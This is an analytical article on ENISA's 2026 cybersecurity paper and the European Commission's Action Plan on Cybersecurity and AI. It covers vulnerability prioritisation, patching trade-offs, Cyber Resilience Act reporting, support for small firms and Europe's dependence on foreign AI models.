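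Member states average 89.91 for supply-chain management by organisations in critical sectors, and 25 of them reach the "advanced" level. Suppliers are still a major concern, partly because having controls doesn't mean an organisation feels prepared. In the survey, 90% of organisations had some control in place, most often a requirement that suppliers hold a security certificate, but only 59% felt prepared for an attack through a supplier. Among smaller organisations, the figure was 39%. A certificate may be enough to pass an audit but not show the customer how quickly the supplier patches security flaws.

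In a separate review of critical sectors in May, ENISA (2026) found that their cybersecurity maturity had been "steadily improving", with banking, electricity and telecommunications ahead of the rest. But according to a summary by CyberMaterial, seven sectors were in what ENISA calls the "risk zone", where a sector's importance exceeds its ability to defend itself. The seven include health, railways, public administration and IT service management.

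Coordination between countries is another weak point. Magenta says the November report found gaps in coordination and crisis management. *EU Auditors Warn Information-Sharing Gaps Are Hindering Cyber Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that in September the EU's Court of Auditors had already criticised the Union's response to major incidents. In the 2025 survey, 81% of organisations said they shared information in some way, but in several sectors newly covered by NIS2, including IT service management, at least half did not.

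### Which flaws to fix first

In its July paper, ENISA advises organisations to spend less effort on finding flaws and more on deciding which ones to fix. It recommends the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates how likely attackers are to use a given flaw, and the Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX), a standard way for manufacturers to state whether a flaw in a component affects their product. If a gateway contains a faulty software library but never runs the faulty part, a VEX statement can save thousands of customers from investigating the flaw.

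The potential gain is large because attackers exploit so few flaws. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 unpatched flaws but time to fix only 100, and attackers will eventually exploit 14 of the 1,000, in line with VulnCheck's estimate of 1.4%. If the hospital chose at random, it would probably fix one or two of the 14. If it used a score that ranked ten of the 14 in the top 100, it would fix those ten with the same amount of work.

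AI could make such scores less reliable. A prediction based on past attacks depends on attackers continuing to prefer the same kinds of flaw. If AI makes difficult exploits easier to develop, flaws that used to be safe to ignore may become dangerous before their scores rise. ENISA warns that low-risk flaws can no longer be treated as harmless, because attackers can combine them. That makes its advice to prioritise harder to follow, even though most organisations cannot fix every flaw.

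### Responding in minutes with people in charge

ENISA wants security teams to take less than ten minutes on average to detect an attack, and less than ten to respond. It proposes using AI tools to collect alerts from different systems, group related ones and contain the damage. It cites research by Palo Alto Networks which found that in 75% of breaches, the victim already had records that should have raised the alarm, but those records were scattered across separate tools. If that is typical, better use of existing records would help even without new sensors.

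ENISA also wants to keep "human review firmly in the loop". This is hard to combine with a ten-minute target, especially as ENISA itself says people are too slow to authorise a response. One solution is to let software take steps that are easy to undo and leave the rest to people. In the gateway example, software could cut the device off from the internal network within seconds of a suspicious login, and an engineer could then decide whether to reconnect it. Remote workers might lose access for an hour, but engineers would not have to rely on software to rebuild the network. ENISA does not say which steps it would let software take without human approval.

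The target may also be stricter than most organisations need. Attackers stole data within an hour in 22% of Unit 42's 2025 cases, so a team that reliably detected and stopped intruders within an hour of entry would have prevented most of the thefts. Many organisations would find even that difficult. In the 2025 survey, 76% had trouble attracting security staff and 71% had trouble keeping them.

### Is automatic patching safe?

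ENISA expects some critical service providers to need automatic patching. It weighs the risk that an update breaks something against the "near-certainty of an AI-driven breach". That exaggerates the risk from a single flaw, since attackers never use most flaws. Whether automatic patching is worth the risk depends on the flaw and the system.

If one update in 200 causes an outage that costs a company 20,000 euros, installing updates automatically costs 100 euros per update on average. If the company instead waits a month for approval, there might be a 1.4% chance that attackers start using the flaw the update fixes, a 5% chance that they then break into this company, and a loss of 500,000 euros if they do. Waiting would then cost 350 euros per update on average, so the company should update automatically.

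A hospital might lose 200,000 euros in an outage, which raises the average cost of an automatic update to 1,000 euros. With everything else unchanged, the hospital should wait for approval. But once attackers are known to be using the flaw, waiting costs 25,000 euros on average, and the hospital should patch at once. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a good policy would probably treat flaws under attack differently from the rest.

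As the people ENISA consulted expected, more frequent patches would also cause more outages, even if each patch remained as safe as before. In one example, a company that went from 200 updates a year to 1,000 would have five outages a year instead of one.

The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024 showed the danger of sending an update to everyone at once. CrowdStrike corrected its faulty update in less than an hour and a half, but customers around the world had already received it. If the company had sent it to 1% of its 29,000 customers first and waited two hours, only about 290 would have received it. Releasing updates in stages is slower, but a two-hour delay is trivial for an organisation whose updates now take three months.

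The evidence on AI-written patches is mixed. CERT-EU's agents wrote patches for the flaws they found, but CERT-EU did not say how many worked. In the contests between AI agents, the defenders left almost half of the flaws open, and their lead over the attackers shrank when they also had to keep the systems running. At curl, one of the 45 findings from Anthropic's scanner came with a patch that would have created the flaw the finding described if the project had accepted it without checking.

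ENISA also foresees this problem and says technical teams will need tools to check AI-written fixes quickly without letting new bugs in. AI-written fixes may save little time anyway, because at curl, checking a report usually takes much longer than writing the fix. An AI tool that could reliably check reports would help curl's maintainers more than one that only wrote patches.

### Reporting flaws under attack

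The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) is an EU law on the security of products that contain software. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to use a Single Reporting Platform to report severe incidents and any flaw in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. They have 24 hours to send a first warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification.

In the gateway example, attackers used the flaw on 20 February, nine days before the patch. If the manufacturer found out on 22 February, it would have to send a warning by the next day. National response teams could then tell hospitals and power companies to restrict access to the device for the six days or so until the patch arrived. Such warnings would help most against zero-days, because customers have no patch to install.

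The duty does not speed up the slowest part of the process, which is customers installing the patch. It also works only if the manufacturer learns of the attack. Most of the CRA's other requirements, such as secure design and systematic handling of flaws, apply only from 11 December 2027.

One objection is that companies will have to report the same event several times. A company that makes network equipment and also runs a critical service could have to report an intrusion under the CRA as a manufacturer and under NIS2 as an operator. If the attackers took personal data, it might also have to notify the data protection authority. In the 2025 survey, 23% of organisations said the complexity of rules across jurisdictions was their main obstacle to implementing NIS2. Only old or hard-to-update systems ranked higher, at 27%.

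ENISA also warns that mandatory reporting and the larger number of regulated organisations will sharply increase the number of reports national authorities receive, just as AI may be causing more incidents. The authorities could have more urgent cases than they can handle, all meeting the legal threshold for action.

The CRA should add fairly little to this burden, because its reporting duty applies only to exploited flaws. In 2026, the US agency CISA added only about one flaw a day to its list of exploited flaws. Manufacturers that use the same component may each have to report the same flaw, but the number of reports should still be far below the hundreds of new CVEs published each day. Incident reports under NIS2 are likely to be the bigger problem.

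ENISA's answer is to make better use of the reports by combining data from the platform, the EU's vulnerability database and NIS2 reports. The Commission also wants vulnerability platforms and databases to exchange data more easily. That would help authorities but would not by itself spare companies from filing several reports. Supporters of regulation can point to the survey, in which 70% of organisations gave compliance as a main reason for investing in security. Not all of the money went on paperwork, since 35% of all respondents said their investments had led to faster or more accurate detection of incidents.

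Reporting could also improve the evidence on AI and attack speed. If manufacturers record when exploitation began, ENISA could eventually calculate the time to exploit without relying on security companies' samples.

### The Commission's Action Plan

On 7 July 2026, the same day as ENISA's paper, the European Commission presented its broader response, the *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which contains nine key actions.

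| Key action | Deadline |
|---|---|
| 1. EU capacity to evaluate AI models, including their hacking ability | 2027 |
| 2. Blueprint for European access to advanced models | last quarter of 2026 |
| 3. Secure platform for testing AI in cyber defence | last quarter of 2026 |
| 4. Guidance on AI-powered threats and safe use of AI | from the third quarter of 2026 |
| 5. Better tools and practices for managing vulnerabilities | from the third quarter of 2026 |
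| 6. Pilot campaign to secure critical open-source software | last quarter of 2026 |
| 7. Grand Challenge on AI-assisted repair of flaws | last quarter of 2026 |
| 8. Access to the computers of the EU's AI Factories | none |
| 9. Training modules on using AI for cybersecurity | last quarter of 2026 |

Five of the nine actions are due by 31 December 2026, so none of those five was late in early December. Two more have only a starting date, so it is hard to say when they are late. But some of the laws behind the plan have begun to take effect. On 2 August, the Commission gained powers to enforce the AI Act's rules on the most advanced general-purpose models, and the CRA's reporting duty took effect in September.

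The first action may come too late for the models that prompted it. If the time horizon that AISI measures kept doubling every 4.7 months, it would more than double between the plan's publication and the start of 2027, and would be about 14 times its length at publication by the end of 2027. The Commission acknowledges that most leading organisations that test models before release are outside the EU.

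The open-source campaign would match projects with sponsors, such as companies, governments or EU bodies, that can offer skilled people or AI tools. This addresses the overload at projects like curl more directly than another scanner would. Sponsors would shorten the queue of reports by providing engineers who can check them, but could lengthen it if they mainly run more scans.

The Grand Challenge is meant to produce an AI system that helps security teams through the whole process of fixing a flaw. The Commission says that AI's ability to find flaws is improving faster than its ability to fix them, which gives attackers an advantage. Even a perfect system for writing patches would do little for organisations that cannot install the patches they already have. The plan tells critical operators to patch faster but sets no target.

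### Can small firms afford it?

Small organisations are the slowest to patch and have the fewest people to run new tools. ENISA warns that small manufacturers may be unable to afford the AI models that could test their products. The Commission's testing platform would not solve this, because participants would have to provide their own model access and tools and pay their own costs.

The Commission offers small firms guidance and encourages member states to use the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, a pool of trusted private providers, for scanning and advice on patching. It also recommends open-source AI models. AISI's tests showed that these are cheap to run, but a small firm still needs someone who can judge the results, and paying that person can cost far more than the scan.

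Another option is for smaller organisations to use managed and cloud services, as Philippou and colleagues suggest, so that specialists handle their security. However, in their survey, 45% of IT service management providers took over three months to patch, compared with 51% of small and medium-sized organisations. A firm that outsources its security to an average provider may therefore gain less than it hopes, and an attacker who breaks into the provider may reach many such firms at once. A small firm should ask how quickly the provider patches and set a maximum patching time in the contract. Of the organisations surveyed, 48% included security requirements in their suppliers' contracts.

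### Who controls the models?

The most obvious weakness of the EU's plan is that American companies decide who may use the most capable models, a dependence noted in the headline of Euronews' *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026). Those decisions can matter a great deal. According to Mosk's study, companies with early access to Mythos more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed.

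The Commission's blueprint would set out which European organisations should get access, how to vet them and how to keep the models secure. It would also encourage developers to announce access programmes early and include a plan in case a company or foreign government withdrew access. The Commission may explore buying access jointly with member states, which could give small countries more bargaining power.

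But the European Commission says the blueprint will not impose new obligations on developers. The Commission's powers under the AI Act do not give it an easy way to demand access either. It can investigate a model, fine the developer up to 3% of global turnover or order the model off the market. These are all ways to reduce risk, and taking a model off the market would leave European defenders with less access. The code of practice for general-purpose AI lists gradual release as an example of a safety measure, so a developer that holds back a dangerous model is doing something the EU recommends.

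In the longer term, the Commission proposes building European models. It warns against depending on "frontier AI systems made elsewhere that others can suddenly switch off". It estimates that independence would take hundreds of billions of euros, mostly from private investors. Under its current budget, the EU is spending 200 million euros on AI for cybersecurity and on protecting AI itself. That is at most a thousandth of the estimated cost of independence, although the two sums pay for different things. A European frontier model is therefore unlikely to help defenders soon.

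Open-weight models offer a quicker way to reduce the dependence, and the Commission encourages their use. Since November, European organisations have been able to download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos 5 on three of AISI's simulated networks. No company can switch off a copy running on a hospital's own computers. But attackers can download the same model, so it gives defenders no head start. The model is Chinese, so a ministry might not trust it with sensitive code, and Europe would still depend on a foreign company for the next version.

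Running such a model on European computers would at least keep the code and any flaws it finds under European control, but many public bodies and small firms lack the computing power. The Commission proposes to open the EU's AI Factories to them for this purpose. This is the only one of the nine actions without a date.
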